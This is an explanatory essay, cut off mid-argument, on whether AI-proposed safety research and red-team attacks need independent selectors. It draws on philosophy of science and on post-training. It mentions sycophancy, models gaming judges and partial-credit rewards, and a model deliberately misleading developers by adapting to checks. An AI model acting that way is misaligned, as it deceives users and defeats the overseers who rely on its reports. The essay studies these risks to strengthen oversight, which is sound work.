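# Independent selection and checking of AI-generated safety research proposals and red-team attacks

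## What happens when a model proposes its own safety research and attacks?

Automated safety research is the use of AI models to research how to make AI models safe. These are language models, programs that learn from large bodies of text and can write prose and code. Developers call a language model an agent when it is connected to tools, such as a code editor and a cluster of processors, that let it work on a single task for hours. Agents now suggest research ideas, write the code for experiments, run them and draft reports of the results. They also do red teaming, which means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses before somebody else does. An attack on a language model is usually a piece of text, such as a question, a conversation or an invented scenario, meant to make the model misbehave.

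Anyone who proposes research, human or model, also leaves some research out. But a laboratory can run the same model thousands of times, and the model may lean towards certain kinds of idea for reasons in its training that nobody has investigated. Should someone or something other than the model decide which ideas to pursue and which results to believe?

A proposal is a research idea that a model has written and nobody has yet carried out. The proposer is the model that wrote the proposal or, in red-teaming, the attack. A selector is whatever determines which proposals go forward or which results count. It can be a person, another model, a set of test questions or an experiment. A selector is independent if its errors are unrelated to the proposer's and the proposer has no influence over it.

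Computer scientists have long used a method called generate-and-test, in which one step produces candidates and a separate step keeps or rejects them. *Autonomous Research Agents*, a survey by Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) of systems that do research by machine, goes back two decades to the "Robot Scientist" programme, which formed hypotheses about yeast genes, tested them and interpreted the results in a closed loop. The best-checked successes of language models use the same method. In FunSearch, a model writes programs that might solve a mathematical problem, and an evaluator runs each one to check. In Eureka, a model writes reward code, the formula that tells a learning system how well it is doing, and the code is kept only if training measurably improves. Formal mathematics is the cleanest case, because a proof assistant such as Lean checks every step mechanically, regardless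 of the model's opinion of its own proof. Without such a checker, selection tends to depend again on the model's opinion. ChemCrow's developers found that GPT-4 could not reliably tell correct from flawed outcomes when it evaluated its own work in their chemistry agent.

Safety research seldom has anything like Lean to fall back on.

### The loop, step by step

Take sycophancy, the tendency of a model to agree with its users against the truth. A user writes that antibiotics cure colds, the assistant corrects him, he insists, and the assistant apologises and concedes that he has a point. Suppose a laboratory wants less of this. It asks a model for ways to reduce sycophancy and also for attacks that will test whether the fix worked. (The numbers below are invented for illustration.)

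The model first writes two hundred safety research proposals and a thousand attacks. One proposal is to add training conversations in which the assistant holds its ground. Another is to penalise any change of answer when the user has offered no new evidence. A third is to find the internal activity that accompanies flattery and reduce it. In one of the attacks, a user claims to be a doctor, states a wrong dose and gets irritated when the assistant corrects it.

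Training a new version of the assistant for every proposal would cost too much, so a selector next picks a shortlist of ten. The selector may be a researcher or a second model that ranks the proposals by promise. No experiment has been run yet, so the choice depends on how the proposals read and on the selector's prior assumptions about the problem.

Then an agent runs the ten. It writes the code, trains ten versions of the assistant and puts the thousand attacks to each.

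Scoring turns the replies into numbers. Some of it can use a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of marking them, so that anyone can compare systems. Marking is simple when a question has a right answer, such as whether antibiotics cure colds. But a lot of sycophancy has no answer key. When a user shows the assistant a weak business plan and hopes for praise, somebody has to read the reply and decide whether it was honest. With ten thousand replies to read, the laboratory will probably use a judge model, a language model that scores or compares texts or behaviour.

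The last step is a report that proposal seven cut sycophantic replies from 40 per cent to 12 per cent. Someone must then decide whether to believe this result and whether to build the change into the next assistant.

Suppose all ten fixes are useless, but each has a one-in-twenty chance of looking good by luck. If their luck is independent, the chance that at least one looks good is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent, and that fix ends up in the report. A held-out test guards against this by trying the winning fix on a fresh set of attacks that the proposer never sees and that nobody used to choose the winner. A fix that won by luck will usually do no better than the others on these attacks.

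### Two selections and three places for bias

Selection happens twice in this loop, first when somebody decides which proposals to test and then when somebody decides which results to believe. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an account of how agents figure in the company's own work, reports that people there still make both decisions when they "judge which ideas and results to pursue".

If the shortlist drops a proposal that would have worked, nothing records the loss, because nobody runs the experiment that would have shown it. If the mistake comes after the test, somebody can still repeat the experiment, provided that the laboratory kept and shared what is needed to do so. Ding and colleagues examined 24 working research systems and found that 83 per cent had released their code, but only 38 per cent had released the random seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run. Without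 a record of the runs, an outsider may be unable to tell whether a reported result was the only attempt or the best of fifty.

Bias can enter the pool of proposals, the shortlist or the score. In the sycophancy project, suppose the proposer strongly favours adding training examples, and none of its two hundred proposals would change how human raters mark the assistant's answers. If the raters' preference for agreement caused the sycophancy, careful shortlisting can't recover the missing fix. The proposer's coverage, the share of relevant ideas or weaknesses that its output includes, is too low.

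The selector may also leave a good but plainly written proposal off the shortlist because it favors proposals that resemble well-known papers. Or the scoring may be wrong. If the judge model counts "you raise a good point, though some experts disagree" as standing firm, the version of the assistant that has learned to hedge gets the highest score.

Attacks also come from a pool, and the arrangement is most fragile here. Suppose all thousand attacks feature a user who gets a fact wrong and then pushes back, and none features a user with a bad poem. If the same model wrote the fixes, they may well address only factual errors. The score will then be excellent because the fixes and the test leave out the same thing, and no number in the report will look odd. Generating ten thousand attacks with that model would make the score more precise but might not add any poems. A held-out test protects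 against scores that are high by luck, but one built from the same model's attacks could have the same gap.

How a laboratory can check for bias depends on where the bias arises. To check the scoring, it can have a second judge, or a person, rescore the stored replies. To check the shortlist, it can run a few of the 190 rejected proposals, chosen at random, and see whether any good ones were left out. The pool has no similar record of what was left out, so the laboratory needs proposals or attacks from another source to compare it with.

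### Why an unknown bias is harder to deal with

If the laboratory knows that its judge model favours long answers, it can instruct the judge to ignore length, cut all answers to the same length, or estimate the effect and subtract it. The instruction may fail, but the laboratory knows what to test for and can give the judge short and long versions of the same answer to check.

If nobody has noticed a bias, nobody can write an instruction that names it. "Be unbiased" does not tell the model what to change. "Give me more varied ideas" helps somewhat, but the model's training still determines what kind of variety it produces, and proposals that look different may still all add training examples. Asking the model to list its own biases may turn up a useful candidate, but the same training produces both the list and the proposals, so both can easily have the same gaps.

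When a bias hasn't been identified, the laboratory needs remedies that work without knowing what it is. It can take some of its proposals from elsewhere, use a selector with a different history, or let an experiment decide where possible. This is the basic argument for independent selection. A selector with a different history has unnoticed biases of its own, but the laboratory can investigate where it disagrees with the proposer. Comparing a model with something outside it often reveals unknown biases, and the laboratory can then apply the ordinary remedies.

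A bias that nobody intended can spoil a research programme even if the model never adapts to the checks on its work. A model that misled its developers on purpose could adapt to those checks, so it would call for stronger defences.

### How much research models already do

AI systems already do part of the research at OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the companies' own figures. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By then, its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. Later that month Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published its own figures in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. According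 to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude "led" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. On a scale devised by the research group Epoch AI, an AI system leads a task when it completes most of it from a high-level prompt while a human supervises. Safety work accounted for about 6 per cent of the computing power that Anthropic used for AI research and development in a sample week in July, and about 12 per cent of the AI-driven part.

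These figures are mostly about running experiments and writing code, so they are weak evidence about who chooses what to work on. Anthropic found no measured area in which Claude worked with full autonomy, which on Epoch's scale would include identifying the problem as well as solving it. At OpenAI, high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of what agents wrote, and over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one human intervention. So, as far as outsiders can tell, people still do most of the selecting. According to an Anthropic study reported in Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*, agents spend around 80 per cent of their session time waiting for human input, which gives a laboratory an obvious motive to let a model do the selecting too.

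On 5 November, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). It attributed most of the acceleration to AI, mainly used as a research assistant. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can only partly check the conclusion.

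Five days later Anthropic declared that it had met a threshold in its own safety policy. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that the threshold is met when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is the plausible cause. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that Anthropic based its finding on what it expects from future models. The company did not consider its newest released model to have met the threshold.

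Views differ on whether to hand safety research to such systems. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that Claude agents can already speed up work on an alignment problem with a single, objective measure of success, and suggests that evaluating experiments could replace generating ideas for them as the bottleneck. *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a UK AI Security Institute paper by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, warns that much alignment research consists of fuzzy tasks, which lack clear criteria of success, and that automating them could introduce many undetected systematic errors into safety assessments, even if no agent intends harm. The sycophancy project includes both kinds of work. Counting how often the assistant gives way on antibiotics is close to the problem Anthropic chose, but deciding whether its praise for a poem was honest is much fuzzier.

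## Does an idea's origin matter if the idea is tested?

If a fix for sycophancy works when a laboratory tests it, it hardly seems to matter whether the idea came from a professor, a language model or random chance. Philosophers of science have a well-known argument for this view. If the argument is right, a laboratory could ignore its proposer's unnoticed biases and put all its effort into testing.

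### Discovery and justification

In *Experience and Prediction* (1938), the philosopher Hans Reichenbach distinguished the context of discovery, in which somebody arrives at an idea, from the context of justification, in which people give reasons for accepting it. The chemist August Kekulé said that he thought of benzene's ring structure during a daydream about a snake biting its own tail. The daydream may interest a historian, but a chemist can ignore it when deciding whether benzene is a ring, because the evidence comes from how benzene behaves.

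Karl Popper thought that there could be no logical method for having new ideas, and that science needed none so long as scientists tried hard to refute the ideas they had. Kronfeldner (2009), in *Darwinian ‘blind’ hypothesis formation revisited*, explains that he was arguing against the belief that observation alone supplies and justifies hypotheses. Popper held that scientists make guesses that go beyond the data, and that a guess gains its standing by surviving severe tests, which it would probably have failed if it were false. David Miller, a philosopher in the same tradition, takes a radical position in *Machine Guessing I*, arguing that all knowledge ultimately depends on blind conjecture and that reason comes in when people select among the conjectures.

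An idea's origin doesn't make it true or false, and a fix that a model proposed for silly reasons may still work. But the origin can affect how severe the test is. If the proposer has seen the thousand attacks that the laboratory will use for scoring, it can write a fix that handles those attacks and little else. A good score then means much less than the same score for a fix whose author had never seen them. The laboratory therefore has to know something about how an idea came about to judge how severe its test was.

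The argument also applies only to hypotheses that are ready to test. A laboratory has to draw up its shortlist before it has any results, and at that point a proposal's origin may be useful evidence. Even with a perfect test, the laboratory can only choose among the ideas that somebody has put forward, a difficulty philosophers call the problem of the bad lot.

### Blind variation and selective retention

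The psychologist Donald Campbell built Popper's trial and error into a general theory of how knowledge grows. He presented it in a 1960 paper on creative thought and a 1974 essay, "Evolutionary Epistemology". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Epistemology* distinguishes two programmes under that name. One explains how brains and senses evolved. The other, which is the subject of the dispute about where ideas come from, uses evolutionary biology as a model for how theories and ideas develop.

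In Campbell's scheme, variation produces candidates, selection discards most of them, and retention preserves the survivors so that later candidates can build on them. *Where Guesses Come From* (Stein and Lipton, 1989) describes the biological version, in which mutation provides the variation, the environment selects, and reproduction retains. In science, the steps are conjecture, testing, and the memories and publications that carry accepted results forward. *The trial-and-error method*, from Principia Cybernetica Web, a website on cybernetics and systems theory, treats Campbell's scheme, Popper's trial and error, and the computer scientists' generate-and-test as the same mechanism.

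A process without foresight can appear to have it. Stein and Lipton illustrate this with an example from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. A con man writes to 1,024 gamblers, telling half of them that team A will win next week and the other half that it will lose. The following week he writes only to those who received the correct prediction, and splits them in the same way. After five weeks, 32 people have received five correct predictions in a row. They may well believe that he can see the future, because they never see the letters sent to the other 992. Successful theories can also seem to be the result of foresight to people who never hear about the failures.

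"Blind" was an unfortunate word to choose, because it has at least three meanings, which Kronfeldner separates.

| Sense of "blind" | What it requires | Genetic mutation | A scientist's guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Every variant is equally likely | No | No |
| Undirected | Whatever decides a variant's success has no influence on whether the variant appears | Yes | Disputed |
| Unjustified | Nobody knows in advance whether the variant will succeed | Yes | Yes |

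When biologists call mutation random, they mean that it is undirected. Kronfeldner takes an exact definition from the philosopher Elliott Sober. Let *u* be the probability that gene variant A mutates into variant a, *v* the probability of the reverse, and *w* fitness. Mutation is directed if *u* > *v* and this is so because *w*(a) > *w*(A). Mutation rates differ from one part of the genome to another, and ultraviolet light raises some of them, but these differences count as direction only if a mutation becomes more common because it is useful.

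Campbell did not use "blind" consistently. In 1960 he wrote that correct trials are no more likely to occur than incorrect ones, which sounds like a claim about equal chances. By 1974 he had settled on "unjustified". This sense differs from "undirected" in how much coupling it allows, meaning how far the standards of selection influence what gets produced. At 100 per cent coupling, every variant would succeed and selection would be unnecessary. "Undirected" applies only at zero, whereas "unjustified" applies everywhere below 100 per cent. A very well-informed guess is therefore still blind in Campbell's later sense, because it might be wrong.

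Other writers work with the scale itself. Simonton, a psychologist and one of Campbell's chief defenders, has written of "degrees of blindness". In *Creative Thought as Blind Variation and Selective Retention*, he describes an idea by how probable it was that the thinker would produce it, how useful it proved, and how much the thinker already knew about its usefulness. Kronfeldner objects that direction can come in degrees but an absence of direction cannot. The two agree about the facts here and disagree mainly about which end of the scale to name.

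In its weakest sense, Campbell's claim may be true by definition. If a discovery is something nobody knew before, then nobody could have been certain of it in advance. Gary Cziko, who defends selection theory in *Without Miracles*, admits that the theory can sound like a tautology when stated this way, but adds that bolder versions exist. Even the tautology is useful, because it implies that a proposer whose guesses go beyond what anyone knows will need somebody to test them, however good the proposer becomes.

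### Selectors that stand in for the world

Campbell recognized that blind search over all possible ideas would take far too long. An animal that tried every response to a predator at random would not live to retain the right one. He proposed the vicarious selector, an internal standard that substitutes for a test against the world. According to Principia Cybernetica Web, once an organism remembers some knowledge that has worked, it can compare new trials with that knowledge and drop the bad ones before acting on them, which is less dangerous than letting the environment eliminate them.

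Taste, for example, lets an animal reject bitter berries without having to learn about each poison by swallowing it. Learning works similarly, according to the preface of a 1997 memorial issue for Campbell in the journal Evolution and Cognition. Natural selection has shaped sensations of reward and punishment so that animals usually learn behaviour that helps them survive and reproduce, and reward then selects among behaviours in place of natural selection.

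These selectors form a nested hierarchy, since each is a product of earlier variation and selection. Natural selection produced the sense of taste, an animal uses taste to choose among foods, and a person uses the memory of past meals to choose among plans for dinner. Campbell placed "thought trials" higher up, in which a person imagines an action and rejects it without acting. He placed imitation, language, the accumulation of culture and finally science above these.

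Every selector in the hierarchy can be wrong. When taste evolved, sweetness was usually a sign of energy, but people can now make sweeteners that provide almost none. A judge model in the sycophancy project can fail in the same way. Its score is a proxy for a careful person's opinion of the assistant's honesty, and that opinion is itself a proxy for whether users come away better informed.

Campbell did not think surviving selection made a belief true. In his last paper, published posthumously in Evolution and Cognition, he pointed out that religious beliefs have survived selection too. He also thought that many selection processes within science work against accuracy, especially those science needs to continue as a social system. He gave reasons for trusting scientific beliefs more than religious ones, but they assume that science sometimes describes nature correctly, which he said nobody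 could prove. An idea's survival is therefore informative only to someone who knows what selected it.

### The objection that scientists' guesses are guided

Most critics of Campbell have attacked the first part of his scheme, since scientists plainly do not guess without direction. Even Stein and Lipton, who defend him, remark that if conjectures were random, it would be a miracle that astronomers so reliably produce hypotheses about asteroids rather than unrelated subjects. The philosopher Stephen Toulmin argued that variation and selection are coupled in science but not in biological evolution. The causes of a mutation are unrelated to what determines its success, but the factors that select scientific ideas also influence which ideas people have. Paul Thagard, another philosopher, added that theories, unlike genes, have people trying to improve them.

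Kronfeldner supports the critics with evidence from psychology and the history of science. Kekulé's knowledge of chemistry, and of benzene in particular, helped him produce the ring hypothesis, whatever part the snake played. Experts are generally better than novices at solving problems that call for some creativity. Creative scientists and artists usually spend about a decade studying their field before their first important work. EURISKO, an early program designed to make discoveries across many fields, still needed a good deal of specialist knowledge to avoid producing nonsense.

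The coupling extends to the scientific community. Heintz (2018), in *Updating Evolutionary Epistemology*, gives the example of calculus, which Newton invented to solve problems in mechanics and which succeeded partly because it was useful there. People understand a new idea using much the same abilities and background knowledge as the person who thought of it, so an idea that came easily to its author may also appeal easily to the people judging it.

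### Can Campbell's theory survive the objection?

The first of Stein and Lipton's two replies is that the randomness may be hidden. A scientist may run through many bad ideas unconsciously, consider them and then forget them, or make a lucky guess and later invent a respectable derivation for her colleagues. They concede that this cannot be the whole explanation, since nobody could believe that Kepler found his laws of planetary motion by luck alone.

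Stein and Lipton's main reply compares guidance with what biologists call preadaptation. A complete wing could not appear through one set of simultaneous mutations. Half a wing is no good for flying, but if it helps with something else, such as trapping insects, selection can retain it and evolution can later build on it. They think the heuristics that guide scientists have a similar history. They define a heuristic as anything that restricts which hypotheses a person produces. Examples include a general rule, such as requiring hypotheses to be testable, the habit of changing an old theory as little as the data allow, and an exemplar, which is a solved problem that scientists use as a pattern for new ones.

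A heuristic may come from another heuristic, but this cannot go on forever. For example, a man looks for his lost keys in his coat pocket because he often leaves them there. He relies on the more general rule that lost things tend to be where one usually leaves them, which in turn assumes that the future will resemble the past. Stein and Lipton think that any such chain ends either in something innate or in a blind guess that turned out well. So a guess can be guided today because earlier guesses, going back to blind ones, succeeded.

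They accept the awkward consequence of this reply, that a heuristic brings some discoveries within reach but puts others out of reach, including some that a person without it might have made. In the same way, a half-wing makes a wing possible but rules out an arm in the same place. Some of the discoveries the heuristic rules out may have been good ones.

Kronfeldner argues that all such rescues fail, and she finds little evidence for hidden randomness. If the mind shuffled ideas unconsciously during a break from a problem, a longer break should produce more insights, but it did not in experiments by the psychologist Colleen Seifert and colleagues. Insight became more likely when people had first reached an impasse and then met a chance clue during the break, which suggests that a prepared mind was recognising something useful. These results do not rule out hidden shuffling, but varied output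 is not evidence for it. Gabora (2011), in *An Analysis of the ‘Blind Variation and Selective Retention’ Theory of Creativity*, argues, for example, that sharp differences between Picasso's successive sketches for *Guernica* do not show that selection produced them.

Kronfeldner's objection to the comparison with preadaptation is subtler. Stein and Lipton treat a scientist's guidance as the effect of past selection, like the half-wing. Kronfeldner agrees that past selection produced the guidance, but the scientist also uses the knowledge that guides a guess to judge it, and a half-wing has no such second role. A giraffe's neck evolved among tall trees, which were not a product of earlier selection among giraffes. A scientist's existing beliefs play the trees' role in the selection of a new hypothesis, but they are themselves the result of earlier selection among beliefs. Past selection explains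 how the scientist came by those beliefs, but coupling is still needed to explain how they steer the next guess.

This leaves the weak claim that guesses can fail and must undergo selection. Kronfeldner accepts this claim but calls it trivial as an account of creativity, because it does not explain how anyone comes up with an idea.

Kronfeldner has the stronger argument about genes. If the same beliefs both generate and judge ideas, the comparison with mutation fails on the point Campbell needed. Her charge of triviality matters less to a laboratory that wants to know whether proposals require testing, because the weak claim is enough for that without a theory of creativity. Much of what Stein and Lipton say about the source of guidance also holds despite her criticism. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Principle of Blind Variation* gives the same explanation, that expectations about what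 will work come from earlier trial and error. Kronfeldner remarks that the two sides now agree on most of the facts and disagree about whether to call them Darwinian.

The agreed facts are the ones that matter for automated research. Mutations arise independently of what natural selection favors, so the environment acts as an independent selector without anyone arranging it. Human thought lacks this built-in independence. If Kekulé had been wrong about how carbon atoms bond, the same error could have suggested a false structure to him and then made it look convincing. To correct the error, he would have needed evidence that did not depend on the mistaken belief.

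### Post-training as a selection process

A language model's guesses also reflect its past training. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next word in an enormous body of text. Post-training then adjusts it towards answers its developers want. One post-training method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), trains the model on problems whose answers a program can check.

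*Self-Evolution Reasoner* (2026) describes the usual procedure. The model writes a group of solutions to one problem, and each solution *i* receives a reward *r*ᵢ of 1 if its final answer is correct and 0 if it is not. The training program then computes how far each solution did better or worse than its group:

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards + ε)

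ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Suppose two of eight solutions are correct. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct solution scores about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The program adjusts the model to make every step of the correct solutions more probable and every step of the wrong ones less probable. If all eight are wrong, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

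In RLVR, sampling solutions is Campbell's variation, the answer check is selection, and the change to the model is retention. *An Evolutionary Epistemology of Post-Training*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, argues that RLVR is a genuine case of blind variation and selective retention. It disputes the view that a model's apparent discoveries merely recombine pieces of its training text or fall back on typical answers. Its examples of new knowledge include solutions by the model GPT-5.4 Pro to several of the open problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The paper contends that if selection produced such knowledge, the credit belongs to the system rather than to the many people who wrote the training text.

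*The Darwinian Mind of the Machine* (van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro, 2026) also supports the evolutionary reading and applies it to language model training in general, describing it as very fast evolution in an environment of pure text. But the claim about RLVR has several weak points.

One problem is the word "blind". After the first round of training, the answer check has already changed the probability of each kind of attempt in the next round. Methods that pass the check become more common because they pass it, as Sober's definition of directed variation requires. The variation is therefore coupled, as in Kekulé's case. Dietrich (2025), in *Mechanisms of Change and Creativity in Nature and Culture*, goes further and calls learning in general "fully sighted", since feedback from the standard guides the learner. This seems too strong for RLVR, where the model gets a verdict on each attempt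 but no directions to a better one. Still, the process is blind only in the weak sense that an attempt may fail, and in that sense Kronfeldner's charge of triviality applies to it too.

It is also uncertain whether the selection creates anything. In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) followed a small model, OLMo-2-1B, through 13 stages of such training on school mathematics problems. Its success rate on the first attempt rose from 58.0 to 61.3 per cent. With 256 attempts at each problem, it could solve 94.5 per cent at the start and 96.9 per cent at the end. They conclude that the training mostly made the model quicker to choose solutions it could already find. The small rise at 256 attempts leaves some doubt about this, and results from one small model on easy problems cannot show whether the same is true of the largest models on Erdős problems.

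The wider literature is divided. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) reviews studies in which training narrowed the range of things the model tried, and the trained model, given many attempts, solved fewer problems than the original. It also cites studies on artificial tasks, built to isolate particular skills, in which success over many attempts rose substantially. If training mainly narrows the range, it is good evidence of selection but poor evidence of new knowledge. Hassid, Adi and Schwartz (2026), in *Post-training is (Massive) Supervised Learning*, describe modern post-training as a return to the older practice of pre-training a model and then fitting it to chosen tasks.

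Mathematics is also an unusually favourable field for producing knowledge by selection, because a proof either holds or it doesn't. Even there, the reward may differ from what the developers want. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes training a model to write code in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. The reward gave partial credit to programs that built correctly but failed verification. Over about 200,000 calls to the checker, the reward on validation problems rose sharply, and later training showed signs of over-optimisation. According to the paper, the higher rewards do not by themselves show that the model had become better at verification, since it might have learned to collect the partial credit.

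### What a trained proposer inherits

Post-training builds the standards used in past selection into the model. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) describes this mathematically, treating post-training as mixing the evaluation's tasks into the model's original task of predicting text. On this account, the model comes to distinguish situations that the evaluation treats differently, even if predicting ordinary text had hardly required it to.

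In automated safety research, a trained proposer's guesses reflect the standards used to train it. If a laboratory tests the guesses by the same standards, the test will tend to repeat the errors of the training. This is an inference from the accounts above, and none of the experiments described tests it directly.

Suppose, for example, that before post-training a model writes a thousand proposals, of which a hundred have a flaw that a certain standard detects and another hundred have a flaw that it misses. Training against that standard might reduce the detectable flaws to ten in another thousand proposals, but it would do nothing to discourage the undetected ones, so a hundred of those would remain. If the laboratory then uses the same standard as a test, 99 per cent of the proposals pass, up from 90 per cent. But the test has become worse at finding flawed proposals, because it now catches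 only ten out of 110, whereas before training it would have caught 100 out of 200.

The real effect could be smaller, because training may improve the proposals in ways the standard didn't measure, or larger, if the standard rewards the flaw. *AdaptEvo* (2026), a study of training with imperfect supervision, describes how a permissive marking scheme can give high scores to work that skips checks of the evidence or applies a rule wrongly. Scores may then rise during training while performance on the task falls. But in one of the study's runs, the marks for the model's working and for its final answers improved together.

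Asking for blinder proposals would not help much, because the same inherited standards keep a model's proposals on the subject and make some of them good, as specialist knowledge did for EURISKO. A laboratory does better to keep the guided proposals and change the test. Suppose that the raters who trained the proposer liked soothing replies, and that it now suggests teaching the assistant to praise users' reasoning before correcting them. A judge model trained on the same raters' preferences will probably approve. The laboratory could instead ask users, a day after the correction, whether antibiotics cure colds. The proposal might still do well on that test, but the scores would no longer depend on the raters' taste for soothing replies. Campbell and the psychologist Donald Fiske examined in 1959 how different two measurements must be before their agreement means much.

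## What can testing not put right?

No test can select a fix that nobody proposed, though a better test can reject a bad fix that an earlier one would have passed. For example, none of the two hundred proposals for reducing sycophancy dealt with the human raters who rewarded agreement. Philosophers of science have argued about this limit for decades, but mostly to decide whether scientists should believe their best theories.

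### The best of a bad lot

Inference to the best explanation is the rule of believing whichever hypothesis would, if true, best explain the evidence. Someone who wakes to wet streets and dripping trees infers that it rained. In *Laws and Symmetry*, the philosopher Bas van Fraassen objects that the rule only chooses among hypotheses that people have put forward, so the winner "may well be the best of a bad lot".

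Believing a hypothesis requires thinking it more likely true than false. A comparison shows which hypothesis on a list is best supported, but that hypothesis is probably true only if the list probably includes the truth, and the comparison can't establish that. Peter Lipton (1993), in *Is the Best Good Enough?*, compares believing a hypothesis on this basis to predicting that a runner will win Olympic gold solely because nobody else in Britain runs the mile faster.

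Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating probabilities, has the same limit. The probability of a hypothesis *h* after evidence *e* is

P(*h* | *e*) = P(*e* | *h*) P(*h*) / Σ P(*e* | *h*ᵢ) P(*h*ᵢ)

where the sum runs over every hypothesis on the list. Bramley, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Local Search and the Evolution of World Models*, call this "pure selection", because the hypotheses are already there and the evidence only moves probability among them.

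Suppose a laboratory thinks its assistant is sycophantic either because it was trained on too few examples of holding its ground or because it lacks factual knowledge, and gives each explanation a probability of 50 per cent. It then trains the assistant for another round on the raters' marks, and sycophancy rises. If this result had a 2 per cent chance under "too few examples" and a 0.1 per cent chance under "lacks knowledge", Bayes' rule raises the probability of "too few examples" to about 95 per cent. Now suppose the laboratory had included a third explanation, that the raters reward agreement, with a starting probability of 10 per cent, leaving 45 per cent for each of the others. If the result had a 60 per cent chance under this explanation, its probability rises to about 86 per cent, and that of "too few examples" falls to 13 per cent. The laboratory could have suspected that its original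 list was missing an explanation, because both explanations on it made the result very unlikely, but it could not have seen this from their ranking alone.

Van Fraassen rejects one defense of the rule, that evolution has given people a gift for thinking of the right hypotheses. He answers that natural selection rewards past success, which doesn't make a new theory likely to be true. Moths in industrial England became dark because the light ones were more vulnerable, not because moths began to have more dark offspring. Post-training, however, does make a model produce more of the kinds of attempt that succeeded. The model therefore probably has something like the gift on problems that resemble its training problems. It is hard to know in advance whether a new safety problem resembles them closely enough.

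Van Fraassen agrees that circumstances can force scientists to choose an option, but he denies that they can force anyone to believe the option is good. A walker stranded in the mountains, who will almost certainly die of exposure if she stays the night, may sensibly jump a crevasse that she doesn't expect to clear. Likewise, a laboratory with a release date may train its assistant with the best fix it has, but that decision is little evidence that the fix is any good.

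A record of success can also give a false impression of coverage. Van Fraassen imagines a frog that notices small moving objects but can distinguish only large differences between things at rest. Its success in catching flies does not show how many animals are sitting still and watching it. Similarly, a proposer that keeps finding attacks in which a user gets a fact wrong may be missing every other kind of attack.

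Other philosophers disagree about what the objection proves. Schupbach (2013), in *Is the Bad Lot Objection Just Misguided?*, argues that if it threatened this form of inference it would threaten every other, and that the rule was never meant to do what the objection requires of it. Dellsén, in *Reactionary Responses to the Bad Lot Objection*, argues that the most influential replies of this sort do not defeat the objection. Davey (2024), in *There Are No Bad Lots*, would repair the rule by letting people use it only once they have justified beliefs about all the easily available explanations, which means fairly late in an inquiry. Even if Schupbach is right about the rule, a laboratory still has to find out whether its list is any good, and Davey's condition is sensible advice for that.

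How much the objection matters to a laboratory depends on what it wants to conclude. A fix for sycophancy only has to work, not to be true, and an experiment can measure whether it works by comparing sycophancy before and after, without testing any rival fixes. If all ten fixes on the shortlist are useless, a sound test will show that. The laboratory need not believe anything false, though it may still miss a much better fix.

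The objection applies more directly to explanations, as the example of the raters shows, and to claims that an assistant is safe. If an assistant resists all thousand attacks, the laboratory knows that it can resist those thousand. But the laboratory wants to know whether the assistant will resist the attacks that users think of next month, and the results are evidence of that only if the thousand were a fair sample.

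### Alternatives that nobody had conceived

Van Fraassen shows that the truth may be missing from a list, but not how often this happens. The philosopher Kyle Stanford tries to answer that question from history. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* explains, he accepts that today's theories are better supported than any rival scientists have developed, but he is concerned about the rivals they haven't developed. In mechanics, Aristotle's theory gave way to Descartes', Descartes' to Newton's, and Newton's to the present ones. At each stage, the evidence scientists already had also supported the later theories, which nobody had yet conceived. Stanford's case studies are meant to show that earlier scientists had failed to think of these alternatives, rather than considering and dismissing them. He concludes that scientists today are probably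 in the same position.

In the nineteenth century, John Stuart Mill thought that there were probably a thousand other possible hypotheses that people could not conceive because they had experienced nothing analogous. The physicist Pierre Duhem applied this worry to experiments. An experiment that refutes the theory that light is a stream of particles proves that light is a wave only if light cannot be anything else.

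Stanford concedes that history gives only fallible evidence, and many philosophers don't accept his conclusion. Philip Kitcher gives a common reply to worries about unknown rivals, which is to ask for an actual rival explanation before he will consider giving up confidence in an accepted one. That demand is reasonable for a theory that generations of scientists have tried to replace, but much less reasonable for a list that a model has just written, because nobody has yet tried to add to it.

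Stanford's evidence also comes from fundamental theories and changes that took centuries, so it doesn't show how often a model's list of fixes for sycophancy leaves out a good one. A laboratory can estimate this by asking a few researchers for their own lists and counting the good ideas that the model missed. The researchers will miss some ideas too, as the scientists in Stanford's history did.

### Does good judgement require good ideas?

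Lipton argues that the bad-lot argument undermines itself because it combines two claims that can't both hold. The first is that scientists can reliably rank the theories they have, and the second is that they have no reason to expect a true theory among them.

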